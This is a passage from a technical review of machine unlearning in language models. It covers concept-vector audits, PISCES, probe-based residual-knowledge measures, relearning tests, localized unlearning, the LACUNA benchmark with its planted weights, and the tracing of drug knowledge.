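Damaging the vector for Amazon Alexa had a weaker effect. The model could no longer name the speaker that usually houses Alexa, but it still described Alexa as a voice assistant that lets people control devices and get information.

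### What an intact vector proves

If a developer says Harry Potter has been erased from a model but the vector still promotes "Hog", "Herm" and "wand", some of the knowledge has clearly remained. A model that was never trained on text about him would be very unlikely to have such a vector. Hong and colleagues therefore call changing the vector a necessary condition for unlearning a whole concept. The condition doesn't apply to single facts, because a developer who wants to remove only the name of Harry's school has no reason to erase everything the vector promotes.

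A vector's top tokens are only associations, like the tokens researchers read from the state at a name. A vector that promoted "Marwick" and "court" would not show that the model knows about the 2011 fine.

A changed vector is much weaker evidence, because the facts may also be in attention layers, in other MLP vectors, or in backup sets like the degenerate knowledge neurons. A developer who knew which vector an auditor would check could damage that one and pass. Needle did almost exactly this, and the Alexa example shows how much knowledge can survive. The auditor would need to know every place the model stores the knowledge. LACUNA, a newer benchmark, addresses this problem by testing against a known location.

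Many concepts may have no clean vector. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with clear, influential vectors, and they acknowledge that others may share vectors or leave subtler traces. Their selection leans toward countries, technology, brands and entertainment. Only about seven of the 105 LLaMA concepts are people, so the search would probably find nothing for Marwick, even if the model knew a lot about her. Still, clean vectors should be the easiest to find and erase, and most methods hardly changed them.

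### Editing a concept across many vectors

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method for erasing concepts that are spread over many vectors. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the MLP output vectors, instead of to internal states, to break each vector into a weighted sum of features. The researchers look for features whose top tokens match the concept. For "Culture of Greece", they kept one with "Greek", "Greece" and "Greeks" and rejected one that also included "Italians" and "Egyptians". PISCES then finds every MLP vector in which a chosen feature is strong, changes that feature's weight, and puts the edited vector back into the model.

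They tested eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter. After each edit, they measured the model's accuracy on questions about the concept and about related topics. They then retrained the edited model on text about the concept, after removing passages that answered the test questions, and asked the questions about the concept again. All the scores below are percentages of the original model's accuracy:

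| Model and method | Concept | Related topics | Concept, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES and RMU looked almost equally good in Llama until retraining, when RMU lost nearly all its effect. In Gemma, MEMIT was about as resistant to retraining as PISCES but did far more damage to related topics. Even with PISCES, more than half of the original accuracy returned in both models. Some of this recovery could be new learning, because a model that had never known much about golf might also improve after training on text about it.

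PISCES gives the features large negative weights, 4 to 50 times the highest weight found in any vector, rather than just removing them. The edited vectors therefore push the model away from the concept. This push could override facts stored in attention layers, which PISCES doesn't edit, much as reversing an entity cell can cancel the contributions of other neurons.

The method worked best when the features were specific to the concept, as they were for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It did worse on uranium, which had no such features. An auditor using the same features to search for traces would have the same trouble with concepts like uranium. In a later comparison on eight of the concepts, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that models answered open-ended questions about as accurately after PISCES as after RMU.

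### Readable information and used information

Other audits examine internal states instead of weights. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measured how much a model's states still reveal about which texts it was supposed to forget. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forgotten data and 0 otherwise, and let B and U be the model's states for that text before and after unlearning. The information about Y in the original state has two parts:

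I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Residual knowledge is the information about Y that B and U share. It was estimated by training one probe on each model's final layer to predict Y and requiring the two probes to agree. Y has only two values, so residual knowledge can be at most one bit.

On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference and 0.08 after RMU. A control model trained without the forgotten authors had 0.002, which suggests that the probes weren't just recognizing differences in wording between the forgotten texts and the others. The ranking was the same in Gemma and Qwen models. Residual knowledge correlated positively with the success of attempts to reverse the unlearning, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.71.

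The exact values are less certain. The original model is the same for every method, so unlearned and residual knowledge should always add up to the same total, but in the Llama results the total ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. The audit measures whether the model was trained on a text, not which facts it learned. It could show that an article about Marwick had left a trace, but not whether the model still contained information about the fine.

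A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use, because later layers may ignore or block it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network, where a useful signal can remain just below a neuron's activation threshold. The signal no longer appears in the output, but restoring a single number from before the suppression partly exposes it. The paper cautions that unlearning in language models may not work the same way.

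*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes another example, a test model edited to suppress a memorized secret. A probe still detected the secret perfectly, but the model gave it a probability below 0.3%, even during further training on related text that never mentioned it. Training on the secret itself brought it back after a single step. The unused information could matter a great deal to a developer who plans to release the weights, though it may not matter to someone who only sees the model's answers.

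Conversely, weights can hold information that a probe can't find in the model's states. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes perform poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. RMU disrupts internal states, so an audit that reads those states may rate it too highly. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the unlearning methods that Goel and colleagues tested, but in Llama 3.1 8B, retraining brought back nearly everything it had suppressed.

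### Restoring the original features

An auditor can also put part of the original model's internal state into the unlearned model and see whether the knowledge returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with image classifiers. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to a class, such as birds, and adjusted those features in the unlearned model:

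new value = unlearned value + α (original value − unlearned value).

With α = 1, this would restore the original value. They used α = 10, which goes far beyond it.

After several of the twelve methods, the classifier recognized no birds, but restoring the features brought accuracy back to 100%. Jang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the methods suppressed the features without deleting them. But the same intervention also brought accuracy to 96–99.6% in the control, a pretrained classifier that they had retrained without the bird images. They think the control's bird features came from pretraining on a much larger image collection. That is plausible, but the intervention may also have supplied the answer by inserting strongly amplified bird features. A control never trained on bird images, even in pretraining, would help to distinguish these explanations.

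Failure to restore the class is also ambiguous. Accuracy stayed at zero after a method that resets some of the layers, and the researchers count this result as real deletion. But the reset layers may instead have learned to use different features, so that they could no longer use the old ones.

The same problem would arise with a language model. If an auditor copied states about Marwick from the original model into the altered one, and the altered model then mentioned the fine, the fact might have come from the copied states. To check, the auditor would need to try the same states in a model that had never learned about her.

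### Networks small enough to read

In very small networks, researchers can read the stored knowledge directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to recognize logical rules, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each rule stands for a concept, and its inputs have recognizable weights in the first layer. The researchers tuned three unlearning methods until the network no longer recognized one rule but still recognized the others.

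They compared the weights for the erased rule before and after erasure, using a distance that is 0 if the pattern is unchanged and about 1 if the two patterns are unrelated. The distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 after task vectors, which subtracts the weight changes produced by extra training on the rule. It was about 1 after distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the erased rule.

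They then retrained the networks on the other rules only. The erased rule came back in 46% of the runs that had used gradient ascent to erase it and 83% of those that had used task vectors, but in none that had used distillation. The weights moved almost straight back toward their original values, so random drift is an unlikely explanation for the rule's return.

The recovery results are better evidence of deletion than the distance. A newly trained network may arrange its weights differently even for rules it has fully learned, so a distance of 1 doesn't show that a rule is missing. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they show that if a rule's pattern in the weights is intact, unrelated training can restore the rule even after the network has completely stopped recognizing it.

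### Relearning from other facts

A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers often retrain on a small part of the removed data. The reasoning is that a model should regain access to stored facts faster than it could learn them from scratch. But if the retraining text includes the fact that a court fined Marwick in 2011, a correct answer about the fine may only show that the model learned it from that text.

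Deeb and Roger address this by splitting the removed facts into two groups, T and V, so that knowing the facts in one doesn't help in guessing those in the other. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. If accuracy on V recovers, the information must have come from the weights, because T doesn't contain it.

They also define complete removal precisely. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the right answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure, removal is complete only if

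I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

meaning that nobody could learn anything about the right answer from the weights after unlearning. The relearning test looks for violations of this condition.

They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included the dates of 20th-century events and questions about hazardous knowledge. Each test retrained the model on 628 facts and asked about 157 others. They measured

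recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that preserved the model's other abilities. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model would still have regained about 79% of its original accuracy above chance.

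Suppose a developer removes the fact of Marwick's fine from a model, along with similar facts about several hundred other people. An evaluator retrains the model on the other people's facts and then asks about hers. If the model answers "2011", and a model never trained on text about her doesn't after the same retraining, the fact was still in the weights.

The fact may still be in the model even if retraining doesn't recover it. Retraining on T works by reversing a general tendency to hide the removed facts, and Deeb and Roger expect it could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. As a harder test, they made a model hide the birthdays of some invented people while still giving those of others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. They aren't sure how well this result carries over to more natural cases.

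### When retraining creates the answer

The main objection to relearning tests is that facts are rarely as independent as they look. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that TOFU contains patterns linking the authors a model should forget to those it should keep. Retraining on the authors to keep can therefore teach a model something about the authors to forget, even if it was never trained on them. Retraining can also raise a multiple-choice score by repairing the model's general ability to answer questions.

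The most direct control is to apply the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger did this with randomly generated birthdays, the model's best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares unlearning metrics, similarly judges relearning by whether an unlearned model improves faster than one trained only on the retained data.

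This comparison can change the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on a few examples of what they had forgotten. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten images than the control that had never learned them, but with photographs of faces, every one produced more. Without the control, any return of forgotten images could have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge.

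A damaged model can also appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten material, while versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. Evaluators therefore also need to test the model's unrelated abilities.

Comparing only the increase in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose one model rises from 30% to 60% after retraining and another from 50% to 65%. The second has the smaller increase but ends up with more of the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this by comparing methods with nearly equal accuracy before retraining and measuring accuracy on held-out facts afterwards.

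Researchers can test an unlearning metric on models whose training data they know. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used 30 small Llama models trained on TOFU's forget set and 30 trained without it. A good metric should separate the two groups and give stable results after a model is compressed or briefly retrained. The paper's own metric, which is based on activation patching, did best overall among the 20 compared.

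These controls are easiest with invented facts, because researchers can train a small model with or without those facts. But a model learns invented facts in a short extra round of training, and they seem to be easier to remove. In Deeb and Roger's tests, the recovery rate for invented birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, which is close to chance. The same methods left most of the facts from pretraining recoverable. To get an equally good control for a real person whose details were in the pretraining data, a developer would have to repeat pretraining without those details, which is usually far too expensive.

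## Localized unlearning and LACUNA: testing against a known location

Relearning tests suggest that most unlearning methods leave facts from pretraining in the weights. This may be because the methods change the wrong weights. In localized unlearning, researchers identify the part of a model that seems to hold the unwanted knowledge, then change only that part. They hope to remove the knowledge more thoroughly and do less damage to everything else. If this works, an auditor checking whether a developer has deleted Ilse Marwick's fine from a model would have good reason to ask which weights the developer changed, as well as how the model now answers.

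Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Later experiments on unlearning produced apparently opposite results.

### Targeting the layers that look up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization helps if researchers choose the right components. They suspected that because causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, it favors later components that extract a fact over the earlier MLPs that look it up. Changing the later components might block one way of expressing the fact but leave the model able to use it to answer other kinds of question.

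They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using the same athletes as the Google DeepMind team. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's state after each layer. Probe accuracy rose fastest between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they updated only the MLPs in those layers when training the models to forget. For comparison, they updated the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random. In other runs, they updated every MLP or the whole model.

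In one test, they tried to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still gave the right answer for those players:

| Components updated | Original question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
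| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original question, but the model still picked the right sport from a list about three-quarters of the time. Targeting the lookup layers worked far better than attribution patching, but only somewhat better than updating the whole model. Accuracy for other athletes stayed at 98% or higher in every case.

The 11% is also suspiciously low. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so a model that knew nothing about the players should score about 25% by guessing. The model may have learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which it could do without losing what it knew about each player.

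A general rule like that would not help in another test, where the researchers changed the sport of just 16 or 64 athletes. In multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup layers than after the alternatives.

The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned when they had used causal tracing to choose which components to edit, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. However, models edited at random components, in all MLPs or throughout the network resisted relearning nearly as well as those edited at the lookup layers. This is therefore good evidence that causal tracing was a poor way to choose components, but weak evidence that the lookup layers are an especially good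 place to edit. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7%, so the test couldn't show which method resisted relearning best.

### Unlearning in the wrong place

Guo and colleagues inferred where the model looks up each fact, so they could have been wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by deciding where a model would store facts before it learned them.

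The researchers first trained a model on the 90% of TOFU's questions about invented authors that it should remember. They then picked 10% of the model's MLP output vectors at random and trained only those vectors on the remaining questions, so everything the model learned in this second stage had to come from changes to them. Finally, they tried to remove that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

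To compare the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, instead of one point on it, Lee and colleagues blended the weights before and after unlearning:

blended weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the model forgets more and usually retains less. The area under the curve of retention against forgetting measures this trade-off, and a larger area is better. Retention and forgetting both depend on how much of a correct answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest.

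| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, planted vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, other vectors | OLMo 2 7B, planted vectors | OLMo 2 7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

NPO is a variant of DPO that needs only examples of unwanted answers. No difference between planted and other vectors was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Results were similar for synthetic personal records such as phone numbers, with areas of 0.482 and 0.473.

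Another experiment helps explain why the location made so little difference. Lee and colleagues trained the vectors to restore each MLP layer's output to what it had been before the model learned the unwanted facts. The other vectors could do this about as well as the planted ones. An MLP layer adds up the contributions of all its neurons, so one neuron's contribution can cancel another's. If neuron A writes Marwick's fine to the residual stream and neuron B fires on the same prompts, a developer can change B's output vector to offset A's without changing A.

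This kind of cancellation matters for deletion. Lee and colleagues scored the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether the planted vectors still contained the original facts. Updating those vectors might have made the facts harder to recover, even though the immediate trade-off was no better.

### Where the results conflict

Guo and colleagues compared parts of the network with different functions, such as early lookup layers and later components that extract the answer. Lee and colleagues compared random sets of vectors from across the whole network, so both sets included vectors from early and late layers. The choice of layer may matter a great deal, even if the choice of neurons within a layer matters very little.

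The two studies also measured different things. The strongest evidence for the lookup layers is that forgetting carried over to multiple-choice questions, and Lee and colleagues didn't make that comparison. In Guo and colleagues' relearning test, random components did nearly as well as the lookup layers, which is close to what Lee and colleagues found.

The results conflict on whether training randomly chosen parts of a model can remove knowledge. In the basketball test, it hardly worked, and the model still answered 95.2% of the original questions correctly. In Lee's experiment, it worked as well as training exactly the right parts. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers, causal tracing and whole-model training, but reused the causal tracing setting for random components. A poorly chosen learning rate could make training fail even in a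 suitable location.

Guo and colleagues think that changing the lookup layers stops a fact from entering the residual stream, whatever the format of the question, but Lee and colleagues doubt that any single region is uniquely responsible for a fact. To settle this disagreement, researchers could repeat the multiple-choice and relearning tests on models with planted facts, comparing the planted location with other locations in the same and different layers.

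### Why one localization method can't verify another

Researchers have no independent record of where an ordinary model stores a fact. Suppose an auditor uses attribution to find the neurons for Marwick's fine, and the developer finds the same neurons with another method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating this agreement as proof of the fact's location is circular. The methods could agree because they make the same mistake.

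Testing the neurons by editing them doesn't solve the problem either, because a change elsewhere in the model may work just as well. Wang and Veitch found this for editing, and Lee and colleagues found it for unlearning.

To test a localization method properly, researchers need to know in advance where the information is stored. In 2024, Chang and colleagues built such a test by fine-tuning only selected neurons to memorize particular passages. They also tested methods by deleting the neurons each method identified. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing these neurons often damaged the model's memory of other passages. Boglioni and colleagues note that the 2024 benchmark did not mix the passages with ordinary language training, and that its creators did not use it to evaluate unlearning methods.

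### Writing invented people into chosen weights

LACUNA, released in July 2026, extends the idea to individual weights in OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. It uses 1,200 profiles of synthetic people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers.

The researchers divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. The researchers then continued each model's pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about the profiles.

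Ordinary text could change every weight. When the text concerned someone in group g, the researchers used

change to weight i = mᵢ × (usual training update),

where mᵢ is 1 if the weight belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. This is a form of gradient routing, a family of training methods that control which weights learn from which data. The models learned fewer profiles than they did when training could change all the weights, but enough to build a test. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, they did not memorize enough.

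The people to forget came from three groups, and the people to retain from the other three. For each type of detail, the researchers chose 100 profiles from each side that the model had memorized. The knowledge to forget therefore came from training a known 15% of the eligible weights, none of which were trained on the people to retain.

The benchmark also makes selective forgetting easier because the model never has to forget and keep the same type of detail. For example, it might have to forget some people's email addresses while keeping other people's driver's license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues designed it this way because some methods performed poorly when the types matched. Marwick, however, might want a model to forget her email address without forgetting everyone else's.

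### Measuring precision

To see whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, LACUNA gives each weight a score based on how much it changed. It then calculates

AUC = (pairs in which the planted weight scores higher) / (all pairs of one planted and one other weight),

counting a tie as half. Here "planted" means a weight assigned to the people the model should forget. A method that changes weights without regard to where the knowledge is scores 0.5, and one that always changes planted weights more than others scores 1.

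For example, suppose unlearning changes two planted weights by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each planted weight with each of the other three gives six pairs. The planted weight changed more in five of them, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

LACUNA scores a weight by how much unlearning changed it, by how far unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the profiles, and by how the unlearning change compares with one made by the same method in a model without planted knowledge. It reports the highest AUC that any available scoring approach gives, which favors the unlearning method.

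Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, is meant to protect other knowledge during an edit. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the network where the knowledge to forget seems to differ from the knowledge to retain. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, trains the model against unwanted answers without choosing a location. The researchers also built OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the planted weights, using a list of those weights that a developer would not normally have.

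These are the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show what percentage of the tokens in the correct answers the model still produced:

| Method | AUC | Facts to forget | Facts to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers but hardly favored the planted weights. Across all four types of detail and both model sizes, its AUC stayed between 0.512 and 0.516, compared with 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad.

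### Why the scores are so far apart

OracleGrad's high score is largely built in, because it could change only the planted weights. The more surprising question is why it didn't score 1. One possibility is that some planted weights didn't change, which would tie them with the weights outside the planted set. If a fraction p of the planted weights changed and nothing else did, then a score based on the size of the change would give

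AUC = p + (1 − p)/2.

With p = 0.83, this gives 0.915. The calculation shows that a method confined to the right weights can still score below 1, though Boglioni and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

SimNPO's low score is also easy to explain. In a simple layer, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is

gᵢⱼ = eᵢ × xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activity at the input and eᵢ is the error signal at the output. Nothing in this formula depends on whether that particular weight changed when the model learned the profile. A planted weight and its neighbor can therefore receive equally large updates. Boglioni and colleagues say more generally that there are many ways to satisfy an unlearning objective.

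AlphaEdit and MemFlex face an additional difficulty because they choose whole components of the network. LACUNA's planted weights are scattered at random, so they make up roughly 15% of the weights in almost any large component. Even a very good choice of component would therefore include many weights that were not planted. The researchers checked precision within the components that these methods could edit, and it was no better.

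LACUNA also tested planting profiles in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much as they did with scattered weights. It used scattered weights because that design makes no assumptions about architecture. A version built from whole neurons would be a fairer test for auditors looking for retrieval hubs, which are more likely to be neurons or groups of neurons than isolated weights.

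### Leakage after further tuning

To check whether the unlearned details could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other synthetic people whom it had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model up to 200 times about each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten and counted the people whose details leaked at least once.

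Many of the email addresses in the forget set came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Fewer leaked after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. The model could have guessed some of the leaked addresses, because an email address often contains its owner's name. Running the same test on a model that had never learned the profiles would show how many.

The pattern was different for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, which are harder to guess. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the test equally well, even though their AUC scores were about 0.5 and 0.9. With MemFlex, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers despite an AUC of 0.500, so a method can pass this test without high precision. The larger model also leaked much less in general, and the researchers aren't sure whether it was more resistant or the test was too weak.

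SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the driver's license numbers of exactly the same people. This may mean some profiles are hard to remove with either method, though the comparison covers only a few people.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise unlearning can be more robust. OracleGrad also damaged the larger model much less, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 1.5 points, compared with 25 to 31 for SimNPO. But the two methods differ in their training objectives and settings as well as in location. A better comparison would apply gradient difference to the planted weights and to an equally large random set, then run the leakage test on both. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with other unlearning methods and found no advantage for the planted location, but they did not test for leakage.

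### Storage and the best place to intervene

Reliably locating a fact in a model may not show a developer which weights to change. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in known sets of parameters. A localization score identified the right set with an AUC of 0.981, but unlearning there gave the better result for only 17 of 36 targets. Updating LoRA, a small set of additional trainable matrices, gave the better result for 35. These numbers suggest that roughly half the facts had entered the model through LoRA. If so, LoRA was the more effective place to intervene regardless of where the fact was stored.

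Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights according to what the planned update would do. In simplified form, each group of weights gets the score

(predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted change in unrelated behavior.

They calculated this for NPO and SimNPO, which have closely related objectives, and selected the same number of weights for each. Only about a quarter of each set appeared in the other (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14). The knowledge was in the same place for both calculations, so the difference between the sets came from the unlearning objective.

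The full method, which can also replace some of the weights partway through unlearning, had a better average score on LACUNA than the comparison methods in all six tests using NPO or SimNPO. Its results with gradient difference were mixed. These tests suggest that a developer can usefully choose weights for unlearning without first finding where the knowledge is stored.

The overlap between the unwanted knowledge and other knowledge also affects how much damage unlearning does. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the clearest separation suffered about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two unlearning methods, and somewhat less damage under a third method.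 LACUNA stores knowledge about the people to forget and the people to retain in separate sets of weights, so selective deletion may be easier there than in an ordinary model.

### What LACUNA can tell an auditor about hubs

LACUNA measures whether unlearning changes the weights that were trained to store a set of facts, whereas the model uses a retrieval hub to access them. Yona and colleagues caution that entity cells may not be the only access mechanism.

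Assigning weights at random doesn't rule out a neuron that provides access to the facts about one person. Each MLP neuron has thousands of weights, and on average about 5% of the eligible ones would belong to any one group of profiles. Training could adjust these weights so that an existing neuron responds to a new name, while scattered weights in later layers supply the person's email address and birth city. SimNPO's score of 0.515 would be the same whether or not such a neuron existed.

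The benchmark also records only where the model learned about a group of about 200 people as a whole, so an auditor looking for a single person's hub would have no known location to check it against.

LACUNA did not test causal tracing directly either. Boglioni and colleagues chose layers 4 to 8 for AlphaEdit based on earlier work and did not run tracing on their own models. AlphaEdit's score therefore can't show whether tracing would have found a useful site.

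Ordinary training may also distribute facts very differently, since it doesn't restrict what a model learns about a person to a preselected 5% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts in ordinary models may not be very localized. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start. But *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that such methods require training from scratch, so they can't help with a model whose knowledge is already spread across its weights.

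Researchers could still use LACUNA's models to study hubs. They could choose one of the synthetic people and search for a neuron that responds to the person's name in questions about email and phone number. They could then test whether switching that neuron off also prevents the model from recalling the person's birth city. If it did, they could switch the neuron back on and change the planted weights outside it instead. If the model lost the answers again while the neuron still responded to the name, that would be good evidence that the neuron gave access to facts that depended on weights elsewhere.

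## Biology and medicine: knowledge wider than one name

Most experiments so far use questions about a named person, place or product that can be answered in a word or two. But for a model, knowing about baker's yeast includes knowing that it is a fungus, how it turns sugar into carbon dioxide and alcohol, and how to bake bread with it.

This makes it harder for an auditor to find a hub. Answering "Why does dough rise faster in a warm kitchen?" requires knowledge of yeast, but the question doesn't mention yeast, just as the question about the Torrin valve doesn't mention its subject. A recipe has no single answer token to trace, because each step depends on the steps before it. Facts about yeast also overlap with facts about beer, sugar and other fungi, so it is unclear where knowledge of yeast ends. The developer who wants to remove instructions for making a toxin has the same problems. Yona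 and colleagues tested entity cells with short factual questions about popular subjects. Nobody knows whether a cell for yeast would matter when a model explains fermentation.

### Tracing what a model knows about drugs

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied activation patching to groups of drugs. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model with further training on biomedical text. Each question named a group and offered two compounds. One question asked which compound belongs to the "vasoconstrictor agents", and a matching question asked about "bronchoconstrictor agents", which made the other option correct. The researchers copied states from the first run into the second and measured

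effect = (d patched − d second) / (d first − d second),

where d is how strongly the model prefers the first question's answer to the other option. An effect of 0 means that the copied state changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the first answer.

States at the group's name had an effect in roughly the first ten layers. Patching a single MLP layer did very little, as in the original causal tracing experiments, so the researchers patched about ten neighboring layers at a time. The average effect at the name then reached 0.76, almost as high as the 0.80 at the end of the prompt. The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the name, whereas Meng and colleagues found the peak at its last token.

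Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may process drug groups differently from other facts. The groups' names could also explain part of the result. Both names in the example end in "agents", so the state at that word starts out the same in both runs, and copying it in the earliest layers can't change the answer.

The researchers also trained probes to distinguish drug groups with opposite effects, such as stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. Probes on single tokens performed close to chance, while probes on the sum of all the name's tokens were almost perfect. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the model spreads its knowledge of a drug group across several tokens.

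The probes are weak evidence for this because the summed version also worked perfectly before the first layer, where the vectors depend only on which tokens the name contains. It could succeed by recognizing two phrases, without any information about what the drugs do. The single-token probes had to classify words such as "nervous", which appear in both names. The patching results are more informative and suggest that an auditor should examine every token of a technical name. But the study covers groups of drugs rather than individual ones, so it doesn't show whether different facts about one drug share a hub.

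Results for larger models are even less precise. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) combines four methods, including patching and removing whole layers, to map medical knowledge in five models. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, it locates knowledge of drugs in layers 15–45, symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, and diseases in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. These ranges are too wide to identify a hub. For three of the four methods, the researchers selected layers that scored above the 75th percentile, a rule that will usually pick out some layers even if the knowledge is spread evenly.

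In most of the models, the internal states for drugs grouped more by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. An auditor might therefore find a neuron that responds to all cardiology drugs and mistake it for knowledge of how one drug works.

### How far biology moves under further training

Suppose an auditor has mapped where a model handles biology, and the developer then trains the model further. The map is useful only if the knowledge stays where it was. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They divided each model into components, each a single weight matrix, and measured the effect I of every connection between components on the output. The distance between a circuit before and after training is

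distance = sum over connections of |I after − I before|,

which they rescaled to make tasks comparable.

They compared the unlearning of two tasks. One was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that someone could misuse. The other was induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. In each case, they trained either all the weights, only the components in the task's circuit, or an equal number of random components:

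| Task to unlearn | Weights trained | Accuracy on the task | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random components | 28.4% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
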